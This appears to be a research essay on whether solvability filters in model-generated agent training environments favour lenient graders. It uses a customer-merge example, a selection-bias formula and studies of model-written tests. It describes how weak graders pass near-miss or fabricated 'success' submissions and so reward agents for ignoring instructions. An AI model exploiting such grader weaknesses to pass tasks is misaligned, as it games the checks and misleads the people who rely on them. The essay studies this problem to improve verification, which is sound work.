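# Do solvability filters favor lenient graders in generated agent environments?

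## How generated environments are built and checked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It issues a command, reads the output, and decides on the next command. The agent practises in a training environment, which has three parts: a task instruction, a starting state that the agent can act on, and a grader, the code that returns pass or fail. The starting state is usually in a container, a small, isolated computer system with its own files and programs. The grader, also called a verifier or a test suite in papers, checks the agent's submission, most often the state that the agent leaves when it stops.

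Take a small office task with customer records. The instruction is:

> The folder /data holds two files, customers_a.csv and customers_b.csv. Both have the columns customer_id, email and updated_at (a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD). Merge them, keep only the latest record for each customer, and write the result to /data/merged.csv with the same columns.

The container holds the two files and a working copy of Python. A correct solution takes a few lines:

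```python
import csv

latest = {}
for path in ["/data/customers_a.csv", "/data/customers_b.csv"]:
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            old = latest.get(row["customer_id"])
            if old is None or row["updated_at"] > old["updated_at"]:
                latest[row["customer_id"]] = row

with open("/data/merged.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    out = csv.DictWriter(f, ["customer_id", "email", "updated_at"])
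    out.writeheader()
    out.writerows(latest.values())
```

Comparing the dates as text works because the format puts the year first, and no customer in the data has two records with the same date. Once the agent stops, the grader opens merged.csv and checks it. How much the grader checks depends on its author, which is now often a language model.

The example is invented, but generated tasks look much like it. In one task from *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent merges a CSV, a JSONL and a JSON file into a single table of email, phone and status. The table must be sorted by email, with an exact header and empty strings for missing values.

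### Why the grader matters and why models write it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. For agent tasks, the reward is usually just the grader's verdict. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 attempts per task for each training batch and gave an attempt a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Training therefore reinforces whatever the grader passes, whether or not it follows the instruction.

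This kind of training needs far more environments than people can write by hand. Gandhi and colleagues say existing benchmarks have at most hundreds of tasks. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* that human-written tasks and successful demonstrations often cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per task, compared with about $0.05 for each task their own pipeline accepts.

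There is also some evidence that adding new environments helps more than reusing old ones. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution by a stronger model, and trained a model to imitate the solutions. They then doubled the data in different ways and tested the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a human-written benchmark of command-line tasks. Doubling the number of environments raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task per environment raised it to 53.8% and a second solution per task to 53.9%. Scores varied by two to four points between runs, so the gap is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the field's move toward generating more environments. Li and colleagues generated 37,484 tasks without human authoring. At that scale nobody reads every grader, so developers have to rely on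 automatic checks to choose which tasks to keep.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*Endless Terminals*, from January 2026, shows the usual sequence. First, a language model writes a task. Its prompt specifies a randomly chosen category (such as log analysis or database queries), a level of complexity, and a scenario, such as an engineer debugging logs. The model returns the instruction and a section, hidden from the agent, with the exact file contents, paths and expected end state. For the customer task, that section would contain the rows of both input files and of a correct merged.csv.

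In the second stage, the model writes a container definition and a set of tests for the starting state. For the customer task, these tests would confirm that both input files exist. The pipeline builds the container and runs the tests inside it. If they fail, the pipeline returns the error output to the model for correction, for up to three rounds. The pipeline discards any task that still has no valid container.

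In the third stage, the model writes the completion tests, which are the grader, from the instruction, the hidden section and the starting-state tests. The pipeline then runs the new tests on the untouched container and requires them to fail, because a grader that passed the untouched container would reward an agent for doing nothing. This is the basic form of what can be called the trivial-submission check. The check keeps an environment only if its grader fails submissions that do none of the work, such as the untouched starting state (a no-op) or an empty output file.

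The last stage tests whether the task is solvable. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, makes 16 attempts, each an interactive session in the container, and the environment is kept if at least one passes. This is a solvability filter, a rule that keeps an environment only if a reference solution or at least one sampled attempt passes its grader. A reference solution is produced along with the environment to show that the task can be done; some papers call it the oracle or gold solution. *Endless Terminals* has no separately written reference, so a successful o3 attempt serves as the reference, and o3 has 16 chances to produce something the grader accepts.

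The filter discarded the candidates that never passed, about half of the total, and left 3,255 tasks. o3 solved roughly half of those in all 16 attempts, so about a quarter of all candidates passed every time and about a quarter passed only sometimes.

Those counts are ambiguous at both extremes. o3 can fail a task all 16 times because the instruction is contradictory, because the grader checks the wrong place, or because the task is sound but too hard for o3. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the last case as a limitation of the method, since the pipeline cannot produce tasks beyond the ability of the model that validates them. A task that o3 passes all 16 times may be easy, or its grader may require very little.

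After training on the surviving tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same pipeline, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on the human-curated Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose graders did not go through the filter. The smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that the pipeline's graders are lenient, since the human-written tasks are also harder and cover fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, in which the trained models lack knowledge.

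### What the solvability filter is for

The filter exists because generated environments often do not work. In the customer task, the instruction might require the latest record when the files have no date column. The container might lack customers_b.csv. Or the grader might compare merged.csv with rows computed from an earlier draft of the input files, so that no correct submission could pass. In each case, an agent would earn 0 on every attempt and learn nothing from training on the task. One successful run rules out all of these faults, at least for that run, without a human having to review the environment.

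Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) uses the two basic checks in their simplest form. In each of its 4,504 tasks, an agent uses purpose-built tools to act on a small database. In one task, a customer named Sarah wants a Swedish massage with any available therapist who does massage. The grader returns 1 if an appointment for that service is booked under her name. It does not check the therapist; the booking tool checks availability and specialty. The reference solution lists the services, lists the therapists and books the appointment, in three tool calls. The first check requires the grader to return 0 on the initial database and 1 after the reference solution is replayed. Prime Intellect calls this "a simple structural soundness check". The second check measures difficulty. A second model, GPT-5-mini, attempts each task 20 times, and its pass rate must fall within a set band, from at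 least 80% for the easiest tier to at most 20% for the hardest.

Other pipelines from 2026 differ in what they require and in the order in which a model writes the grader and the solution. The table includes *Envs-FORGE*, the recursive method of Li and colleagues, and the *LiteCoder-Terminal* pipeline (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which produced 602 environments.

| Pipeline | Order of writing | Condition for keeping an environment | Trivial submissions |
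|---|---|---|---|
| *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi and colleagues) | Instruction, container, grader, then solution attempts | At least 1 of 16 attempts passes | Untouched state must fail |
| *General Agent* (Prime Intellect) | Grader, then reference solution | Reference scores 1; second model's pass rate falls in the target band | Initial database must score 0 |
| *Envs-FORGE* (Wu and colleagues) | All parts in one joint rewrite | Reference earns reward 1 | No such run among the listed checks |
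| *Recursive Synthesis* (Li and colleagues) | Reference solution, then grader, then instruction | Reference passes in a fresh container; every checked requirement is stated or inferable | Plan names shortcuts that the grader must reject |
| *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng and colleagues) | Instruction, container, reference solution, then grader | Expected files exist after each stage | Prompt tells the grader's author to imagine a lazy agent |

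*LiteCoder-Terminal* uses a weaker filter than the others. Peng and colleagues treat the existence of a runnable solution as proof that a task is solvable, and they use that solution as a reference point for the grader. But the gate at the end of each stage checks only for the expected files, and the paper does not state that the solution must pass the finished grader. It may therefore not be a solvability filter at all in the sense used above.

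The order in which the model writes a task's instruction and solution affects how often the task passes validation. Li and colleagues ran their pipeline both ways for three rounds. On average, 41.8% of candidates passed when the model wrote the instruction first, compared with 65.9% when it wrote the solution first. Reusing accepted tasks as seeds for the next round raised these figures to 55.0% and 74.1%. Li and colleagues take the higher solution-first rates as a sign that those tasks are more internally consistent, which seems right. The rates are weaker evidence that the graders are good, because they measure agreement between a solution and a grader, and a grader fitted to an existing solution will tend to agree with it even where the solution is wrong.

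Peng and colleagues worry about the opposite result, that a grader written after the solution will overfit to it and reject other valid approaches. *Terminal-Universe* avoids the dependence in both directions because the model that writes the tests sees the instruction and the initial workspace but never a solution. Wu and colleagues then apply the filter to individual attempts and keep those that pass every test as examples for a model to imitate.

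The extra condition in *Recursive Synthesis* requires everything the grader checks to appear in the instruction or follow from the files in the workspace. This protects the agent from hidden demands, but it does not require the grader to check everything the instruction asks for. Li and colleagues' own audit found that graders often do not, with tests reflecting a median share of 0.42 of the stated requirements in the first round and 0.57 in the fifteenth. In the customer task, a grader that checked the file path and column names but did not check the dates would satisfy the condition. It would pass both the correct solution above and a script that kept every customer's oldest record.

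*Endless Terminals* lost half of its candidates at this filtering step, and *Envs-FORGE* needed 291 generation attempts to reach 100 accepted environments, even with a model repairing some of the failures. Selection on this scale can change the mix of environments that remain. The filters select for agreement between a solution and a grader, both usually written by a model. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu and colleagues write that a reward of 1 for the reference solution "certifies internal task consistency". A flawed solution can also be consistent with its grader if the grader is too loose to detect the flaw. Does keeping an environment only when some solution passes its grader therefore favor lenient graders, which also pass submissions that break the task's requirements?

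## What it means for a grader to be lenient

A grader can fail correct submissions or pass wrong ones, so one number cannot describe its quality. The true-accept rate is the share of correct submissions that the grader passes. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong submissions of a stated kind that it passes. An ideal grader has a true-accept rate of 100% and a false-accept rate of 0% for every kind of wrong submission. A lenient grader has a false-accept rate above 0% for at least one kind, and an over-strict grader fails at least some correct submissions. A grader can be both lenient and over-strict, for example, if it requires a column that the instruction never mentions and ignores everything else in the file.

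A false-accept rate needs to be reported for a stated kind of wrong submission, because some kinds are much easier to catch than others. Almost any test that opens the output file will fail a trivial submission in which the agent wrote no file. A near-miss does most of the task but breaks one requirement, and only a test for that requirement will catch it.

### Five graders for the customer task

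Suppose the two input files in the customer task hold four records between them:

| File | customer_id | email | updated_at |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers_a.csv | 1 | ana@old.example | 2025-01-10 |
| customers_a.csv | 2 | ben@mail.example | 2025-03-02 |
| customers_b.csv | 1 | ana@new.example | 2025-06-01 |
| customers_b.csv | 3 | cy@mail.example | 2025-02-20 |

Only customer 1 appears twice, and merged.csv should keep that customer's June record. Here are five graders that a model might write:

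```python
import csv, glob

COLUMNS = ["customer_id", "email", "updated_at"]
LATEST = [
    ["1", "ana@new.example", "2025-06-01"],
    ["2", "ben@mail.example", "2025-03-02"],
    ["3", "cy@mail.example", "2025-02-20"],
]
EARLIEST = [["1", "ana@old.example", "2025-01-10"]] + LATEST[1:]

def read(path):
    # Returns the header and the rows; both are empty if there is no content.
    try:
        with open(path, newline="") as f:
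            lines = list(csv.reader(f))
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return [], []
    return (lines[0], lines[1:]) if lines else ([], [])

def accurate():
    header, rows = read("/data/merged.csv")
    return header == COLUMNS and sorted(rows) == sorted(LATEST)

def over_strict():
    header, rows = read("/data/merged.csv")
    return header == COLUMNS and rows == LATEST

def partly_lenient():
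    header, rows = read("/data/merged.csv")
    return header == COLUMNS

def vacuous():
    return any(read(p)[0] == COLUMNS for p in glob.glob("/data/*.csv"))

def shared_mistake():
    header, rows = read("/data/merged.csv")
    return header == COLUMNS and sorted(rows) == sorted(EARLIEST)
```

The accurate grader checks that the rows match the correct ones, in any order. The over-strict grader also requires a particular order, which the instruction doesn't specify. The partly lenient grader from the earlier example checks only the file's path and columns.

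A vacuous grader, the extreme case of leniency, passes even a trivial submission. The one in this example searches the folder for any CSV file with the right columns, to find output saved under an unexpected name. The two input files already have those columns, so the search succeeds before the agent does anything. The last grader checks as much as the accurate one, but its expected rows contain each customer's earliest record.

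The table gives their verdicts on six submissions. The file with duplicates simply joins the two inputs, so customer 1 appears in it twice.

| Submission | Correct? | Accurate | Over-strict | Partly lenient | Vacuous | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | No | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Empty merged.csv | No | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Duplicates left in | No | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
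| Earliest record kept | No | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Latest records, customers in order 1, 2, 3 | Yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Latest records, customers in order 3, 2, 1 | Yes | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The partly lenient grader passes both near-misses and rejects both trivial submissions, so its false-accept rate is 100% for near-misses and 0% for trivial submissions. Pooling the four wrong submissions gives a rate of 50%. Adding ten more submissions that do nothing would lower the pooled rate to 14% with no change to the grader. A single false-accept rate therefore means little without a description of the wrong submissions used to measure it.

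The true-accept rate also depends on which submissions the tester tries. The over-strict grader passes one correct file out of two, but it would look perfect to someone who tested only the file with rows in the order 1, 2, 3, the order the solution shown earlier uses. Even the accurate grader is accurate only on these six submissions. It would fail a file with the columns in a different order, which some readers of the instruction would allow.

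### Two ways for a flawed reference to pass

Suppose the model writing the reference solution types `<` where it needs `>`. The script runs without an error and keeps the earliest record for each customer. This reference is flawed because it breaks one of the task's requirements. Its output is the fourth submission in the table, which three of the five graders pass.

The partly lenient and vacuous graders pass the flawed script because they never compare the dates, which is leniency. The last grader passes it because it requires the same rows that the script produces. This is a shared error, meaning that the solution and the grader contain the same mistake. In all three cases, a solvability filter records that the reference passes.

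The lenient graders pass a correct submission as well as the flawed one, whereas the grader with the shared error fails the correct one. In training with the partly lenient grader, an agent earns the reward whichever record it keeps, so it has no incentive to attend to the dates. With the shared error, an agent that follows the instruction earns nothing and one that keeps the oldest records earns the full reward, so the agent is trained to do the opposite of the instruction.

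The distinction between wrong and lenient applies to each requirement separately. A grader that expected the earliest dates and never checked the emails would be wrong about the dates and lenient about the emails. Applying the test also requires a submission known to be correct, which a pipeline lacks if its only solution is the flawed reference.

Experiments on code suggest that shared errors are common when a model writes tests after writing a faulty program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve Python problems from three benchmarks, ten times per problem. For each problem, they took the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the one with the best-hidden fault. They then asked for tests of that program, and counted a test as detecting the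 fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

Those percentages mix leniency with shared error, because a test can miss a fault either by never triggering it or by expecting the wrong output. Konstantinou and colleagues also measured how often the tests triggered the faulty behavior. Tests written from the description alone often triggered it least but detected it most. The tests written with the code in view probably triggered the fault but expected the wrong output, since a failure to trigger it does not explain their lower detection. The experiment did not check the expected outputs directly, but *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) describes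 a case in which a model was shown buggy code, treated the faulty behavior as intended, and wrote a test that asserts it.

Adding the description back to the code let the models' tests detect only about two percentage points more faults than tests from the code alone. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own tests did not close the gap either. Neither 14% nor 25% gives a typical false-accept rate, because the experiment selected for faults that are hard to find.

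### How model-written graders err before any filter

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write each sort of grader, using graders that no solvability filter had selected. It used 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them the grader judges an agent's function calls, in 80 it judges the agent's actions or the state they produce, and in 47 it judges a software patch. For each task, a model received the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and wrote a grader. The model had no reference solution, but it could test its drafts on submissions it made up.

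Yin and colleagues then ran the finished graders on a total of 4,993 hidden submissions. The 1,566 correct submissions included one reference per task, plus variants with a different format or approach. The 3,427 wrong submissions included 2,629 ordinary errors, which ranged from untouched starting states to near-misses, and 798 attacks, such as a fabricated sign of success.

The main comparison ran 19 models in the same harness, the program that manages a model's calls and tools. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct submissions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. Every model's graders were worse at passing correct work than at rejecting wrong work. On this evidence, the typical fault of a model-written grader is being too strict.

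The rejection figures do not convert directly into false-accept rates, because a grader that crashed or timed out was not credited with a rejection. The published counts separate crashes and timeouts from false accepts. The table below gives both for six of the models, as shares of all submissions of each kind. Its figures differ slightly from the ranges above, which weight every task equally.

| Author of the graders | Correct submissions passed | Ordinary errors passed | Attacks passed | Wrong submissions with no verdict |
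|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 64.6% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 14.8% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.3% | 11.8% | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.7% | 8.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 22.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.3% |

For 18 of the 19 models, the false-accept rate is higher for attacks than for ordinary errors, so leniency also varies here with the kind of wrong submission. The published counts combine near-misses with untouched starting states and partial work, so the false-accept rate for near-misses alone could be well above the figures for ordinary errors.

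The over-strictness is also very uneven across tasks. Many graders failed every submission, right or wrong. In the records Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine models, these graders caused 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections. In a separate batch, GPT-6-astra wrote 222 graders under each of four settings, and between 68 and 75 graders in each setting failed every submission.

A grader that rejects everything rejects every wrong submission, so a high rejection rate on wrong submissions can hide the fact that it is useless. In the setting with 75 such graders, the average true-accept rate was 64.0% and the average false-accept rate was 5.0%. Without those 75, the remaining 147 graders passed about 97% of correct submissions and about 7.6% of wrong ones. The graders therefore look like two groups, one useless and one fairly good but slightly lenient, rather than a single set of moderately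 strict graders. The solvability filter discards the useless group, since a grader that fails everything will fail the reference whatever its quality.

The graders that failed all correct work often did so because of one unjustified check. In one retail task, the grader checked for an order with three office items. Its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct submissions. In a task on Django, a Python web framework, the grader rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, which is where the correct fix belonged. The model that wrote this grader had tested it on its own fix, which changed a different file and passed. When a grader's author also writes the test solution, both can depend on the same wrong assumption, so a pass is weak evidence that the grader accepts correct work.

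How lenient model-written graders are depends on the type of task. On function calls, the 19 models had an average true-accept rate of 79.2%, and eight of them were better at passing correct work than at rejecting wrong work. The average was 40.2% for patches and 27.7% for tasks judged by the agent's actions or the resulting state, which most resemble the customer task. For example, GPT-6-astra's graders passed 92.8% of correct submissions and 17.1% of attacks on function calls, but 31.0% and 0.2% on action and state tasks.

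The graders for one function-call task resembled those in the customer example. The agent had to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. The GPT-5.6-sol grader could not parse the profile text and rejected all six correct submissions. The Claude Opus 4.8 grader checked the new location but did not adequately check the other fields, so it passed all six correct submissions and 12 of the 18 wrong ones. The Kimi K3 grader also checked the other fields, and it passed all six correct submissions and only two of the wrong ones.

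More reasoning did not reliably make graders more accurate. On the function-call tasks, raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high led to 63 more of the 734 correct submissions being accepted, and none being newly rejected. But it also led to 128 new false acceptances and corrected only three. The main *VerifierBench* score, which is the true-accept rate plus the rejection rate minus 100, still rose by 3.9 points for these tasks. A developer who compared graders by that score, or by how many correct solutions they pass, would choose the more lenient set. This result comes from one model in one harness, with a single generation at each effort level. In another harness, the same score fell slightly.

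### Terminal tasks and the sight of a reference

The environments in question are mostly for agents that work at a command line, but *VerifierBench* has no tasks from Terminal-Bench. Screening removed all 37 candidates because their official graders had faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covered this setting with 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote graders for these tasks in seven general-purpose harnesses and in the Veritas harness, which was built for writing graders. The Veritas harness adds instructions on what evidence the grader will see and on avoiding unnecessarily strict comparisons.

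The resulting graders passed between 30% and 45% of the reference solutions, with Veritas at the top of the range. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, which greatly lowers some of these figures. One harness, pi, produced no verdict on 67 of 189 submissions. But Veritas lacked only 7 verdicts, so its graders must have rejected most of the references they did not pass. In the same paper's audit of published benchmarks, the official graders more often erred toward leniency.

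The Veritas graders again did best on the easiest kind of wrong submission, the no-op, which they rejected on 97% of tasks. They rejected 89% of the submissions made by cutting the reference script short or corrupting its output. The no-op figure partly reflects filtering, because every harness had one chance to rewrite a grader that crashed or passed a submission known to be wrong, such as the initial state.

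Vacuous graders still got through. In one task from a companion science benchmark, the agent writes a function that locates damage on a plate. The starting environment contains a placeholder that always returns the plate's center. A grader from OpenCode, one of the general-purpose harnesses, checked only that each answer was a point on the plate, so it passed the untouched placeholder, though it failed an emptied solution file. The verdict can therefore depend on which trivial submission a pipeline tries.

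Another case shows how a lenient grader can get a perfect result on a small set of submissions. The task asks for the positions of certain cysteines, a type of amino acid, in six protein sequences. Two general-purpose harnesses, each running a different model, produced graders that required a guessed answer. Both guesses were wrong, so both graders failed the reference. Veritas graders by the same models checked only the format and whether every listed position held a cysteine. They passed the reference and failed all six wrong submissions, which had either no answer file or a damaged one. The test set contained no answers that listed the wrong cysteines in the right format, which these graders should also pass.

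In both studies, the models wrote graders without a reference solution. Many pipelines provide one. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which turns recorded command-line sessions into tasks, generates its tests from the instruction and the reference solution. The pipeline in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) gives the model the instruction, the environment and the solution, and tells it to make sure all tests pass after the solution runs. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi and colleagues give the model the expected end state but no solution.

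Graders written from a reference solution should reject that solution much less often than the 55% to 70% in *Veritas*, but they should also share its errors more often. Neither *VerifierBench* nor *Veritas* can measure this increase in shared errors, because their graders' authors never saw the solutions and so could not copy mistakes from them. A grader and a solution could still contain the same mistake if both authors misread an unclear instruction in the same way.

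Pass rates can also be high without a reference. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither sees the other's work. The agent writing the tests works from a description of what to validate and revises each test against a list of criteria. When the developers applied this method to tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, the official solutions passed the new tests on 91% of the sampled tasks. The tasks and methods differ too much from those in *Veritas* to say what accounts for the gap. The 91% pass rate also doesn't show whether the tests are lenient, since the vacuous grader in the customer example would have a pass rate of 100%.

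## Why passing the reference solution favors lenient graders

Suppose the model that writes the reference solution for the customer task produces the flawed script, which keeps each customer's earliest record. The accurate grader correctly fails this script, so the pipeline discards the environment with that grader, while the partly lenient grader passes it, and that environment goes into the training set. If the model had written a correct script, the pipeline would have kept both environments.

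The argument has three premises: some reference solutions are flawed, graders differ in leniency, and more lenient graders pass flawed references more often. The last premise is nearly true by definition, but only for leniency toward the kinds of mistakes that references contain. A reference usually comes from an honest attempt at the task, so a flawed reference is usually close to correct. The filter therefore gives no advantage to a grader whose only weakness is accepting fabricated signs of success.

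### The odds of a lenient grader

Let c be the chance that a reference solution is correct, and let a be the chance that a lenient grader passes a flawed one. Assume for now that accurate and lenient graders both pass every correct reference, and that c is the same for both.

An environment with an accurate grader survives only if its reference is correct, which has probability c. An environment with a lenient grader also survives in a fraction a of the remaining cases, so its chance is c + a(1 − c). The ratio of the two chances is the factor by which the filter multiplies the odds of lenient to accurate graders:

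```
[c + a(1 − c)] / c  =  1 + a(1 − c)/c
```

The factor is 1, meaning no bias, if every reference is correct or if lenient graders never pass a flawed reference. Otherwise it is above 1.

This example uses 1,000 generated environments with c = 0.7. The mix of graders is invented, though the share that reject everything is close to what Yin and colleagues found for GPT-6-astra.

| Grader | Generated | Chance of surviving | Survivors |
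|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 400 | 0.7 | 280 |
| Rejects everything | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly lenient (a = 0.8) | 200 | 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.94 | 188 |
| Vacuous (a = 1) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 568 |

Lenient graders, including the vacuous ones, are in 30% of the generated environments and 50.7% of the survivors. Much of that rise comes from removing the 300 useless graders, which alone would leave 300 lenient graders among 700, or 42.9%. The remaining 7.8 percentage points arise because the filter passes lenient graders more often than accurate ones, and only this part is the bias in question.

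The filter still helps in this example, lowering the share of flawed references from 30% to 13.7% and raising the share of accurate graders from 40% to 49.3%. But all 78 flawed references that pass have a lenient grader, and the filter discards 120 accurate graders because their references are flawed.

### The general form

Real graders do not fall into four neat types. Give each grader a true-accept rate t, for correct references, and a false-accept rate f, for flawed ones. The chance that its environment survives is then s = ct + (1 − c)f. The average f among survivors is E[fs]/E[s], where E means the average over all generated graders. Subtracting the original average E[f] leaves Cov(f, s)/E[s], and substituting for s gives the change:

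```
rise in average f  =  [c·Cov(t, f) + (1 − c)·Var(f)] / E[ct + (1 − c)f]
```

The covariance Cov(t, f) is positive if graders that pass more correct work also tend to pass more flawed work. The variance Var(f) measures how much graders differ in leniency. In the example, the average false-accept rate rises from 26% to 44.1%.

The covariance term applies when the reference is correct. The filter then favors graders that pass correct work, which also favors lenient graders if those that pass more correct work tend to pass more wrong work. Graders that reject everything create this correlation because they pass neither. In the main comparison by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6-astra's graders failed to reject 5.4% of wrong submissions. If about a third of those graders rejected everything, as in the model's separate batch, removing them would raise this rate to about 8% without making any grader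 more lenient. This estimate is only illustrative because it combines two batches.

The covariance can also be negative, since a badly written grader can make both kinds of error. For example, a pool might be half accurate graders and half careless ones that pass 50% of correct references and 50% of flawed ones. With c = 0.9, the filter keeps 90% of the accurate graders but only 50% of the careless ones, which lowers the average false-accept rate from 25% to about 18%.

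When Yin and colleagues moved Qwen3.7 Plus to the Codex harness, its rejection of wrong submissions rose from 82.6% to 92.1%, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 57.6% to 34.0%. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Code improved both rates. A pipeline's developers therefore can't know the sign of the covariance without measuring it.

The variance term covers the case where the reference is flawed, and it can't be negative. Among graders that pass all correct work, t is constant, so the covariance is zero and only the variance term remains. In the example, this term raises the average false-accept rate of the 700 useful graders from 37.1% to 44.1%.

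The term is also zero when graders do not differ. If every grader passed every flawed reference, the filter would have no strict graders to remove, and the environments would be equally bad before and after filtering. A small selection effect is therefore not evidence that the graders are good.

### The same filter in software testing

Software engineers met this problem earlier, in tools that write tests for existing code. The code corresponds to the reference solution, and the tests correspond to the grader. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which adds model-written tests to those Meta's engineers already have. The tool runs each new test on the current code and discards it if it fails. A failing test may have found a bug, but Alshahwan and colleagues think a wrong assertion is more likely,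 and the tool has no automatic way to distinguish the two. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built correctly and 57% passed on every run.

The rule suits Meta's purpose because the tests are meant to catch later changes that break existing behavior, and engineers review each suggestion before it enters the codebase. A grader for training has to judge new solutions against an instruction, so agreement with one existing solution is much less useful.

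Before TestGen-LLM appeared, the survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that generated tests could contain wrong expectations and then fail when someone fixed the code. Newer models still produce many tests that the filter would reject. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about half of the tests from plain prompting passed.

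Meta's guess that most failing tests are wrong has some indirect support. *Nexus* (2025) classified the errors in incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks. On each benchmark, roughly 80% or more were wrong expected outputs, and the rest were invalid inputs. These figures cover only incorrect tests, so they do not measure how likely a failing test is to have found a bug, which depends on how often the code is wrong.

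In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran three test generators on 287 programs by students in an introductory Python course, all of them faulty. GitHub Copilot writes tests without running them. CoverAgent, an open-source tool that follows Meta's design, discards tests that fail on the current code. CoverUp sends failures back to the model for repair. Mathews and Nagappan then ran the resulting test suites on both the faulty program and a correct one.

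The table gives their counts. The second column is calculated from the first and includes only the Copilot suites that pass on the faulty program.

| Result for the suite | Copilot, unfiltered | Copilot, after a pass filter | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the bug (fails faulty, passes correct) | 194 (67.6%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the bug (passes both) | 15 (5.2%) | 15 (55.6%) | 116 (40.4%) | 29 (31.9%) |
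| Requires the bug (passes faulty, fails correct) | 12 (4.2%) | 12 (44.4%) | 171 (59.6%) | 62 (68.1%) |
| Fails both | 66 (23.0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 287 | 27 | 287 | 91 |

Mathews and Nagappan stress that Copilot's share is 4.2%, compared with 59.6% and 68.1% for the other two tools. Selection alone explains most of the gap, since the simple pass filter raises Copilot's share to 44.4%. The rest could come from the tools' repeated attempts and repairs, or from differences in the underlying models.

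A suite that misses the bug is lenient, and one that requires the bug contains a shared error. When c = 0, only these two kinds of suite can pass the filter. Tests that fail on faulty code are often correct, and the tools discarded many of these. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, which was 27% of the tests it rejected. CoverUp rejected 400 such tests, or 63%.

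Mathews and Nagappan also tried the filtered tools on a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, where the Morse code for the digit 1 had been wrong for more than three years. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

The table counts whole suites, and a suite probably lands in the "requires the bug" row if just one of its tests fails on the correct program. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, later counted individual tests and found a different balance. They had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty Java methods from real projects, and ran every test on both the faulty and repaired versions. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the repaired one, which means they missed the bug without requiring it.

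Only 3.8% of generated tests required the bug, and 3.0% caught it. Keeping only the tests that pass on the faulty code would raise the share that require the bug to 6.2% and remove all those that catch it. On this evidence, tests that pass flawed code are mostly lenient, because they do not check the faulty behavior. Tests that require the bug are rarer, but a suite is more likely to contain one than any single test is to be one. On average, 62 of the 318 methods had at least one test that required the bug, and 45 had at least one that caught it.

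TestGen-LLM and CoverAgent also require each new test to increase coverage, the amount of code that the tests run. This does little to correct the selection for lenient graders. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* points out that tests can run faulty code without detecting the fault.

### When the grader depends on the reference

The odds formula assumes that a reference is equally likely to be correct whichever grader it comes with. Generated environments can break this assumption in several ways, and not all of them increase the bias.

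If the grader's author sees the solution, a flaw in the solution can change the grader. Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the repaired methods, and 8.5% of those tests would have caught the original bug, compared with 3.0% of the tests written from the faulty methods. When the models worked only from a model-written description of the code's purpose, the number of methods with at least one bug-catching test rose from 45 to 73.

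Basing a grader on the reference solution makes the grader worse but can reduce the filter's bias. A grader written around a flawed reference will tend to pass it, so the filter has fewer accurate graders to discard. Pipelines that hide the solution from the grader's author should start with better graders, but the filter should then discard more of them because they fail flawed references.

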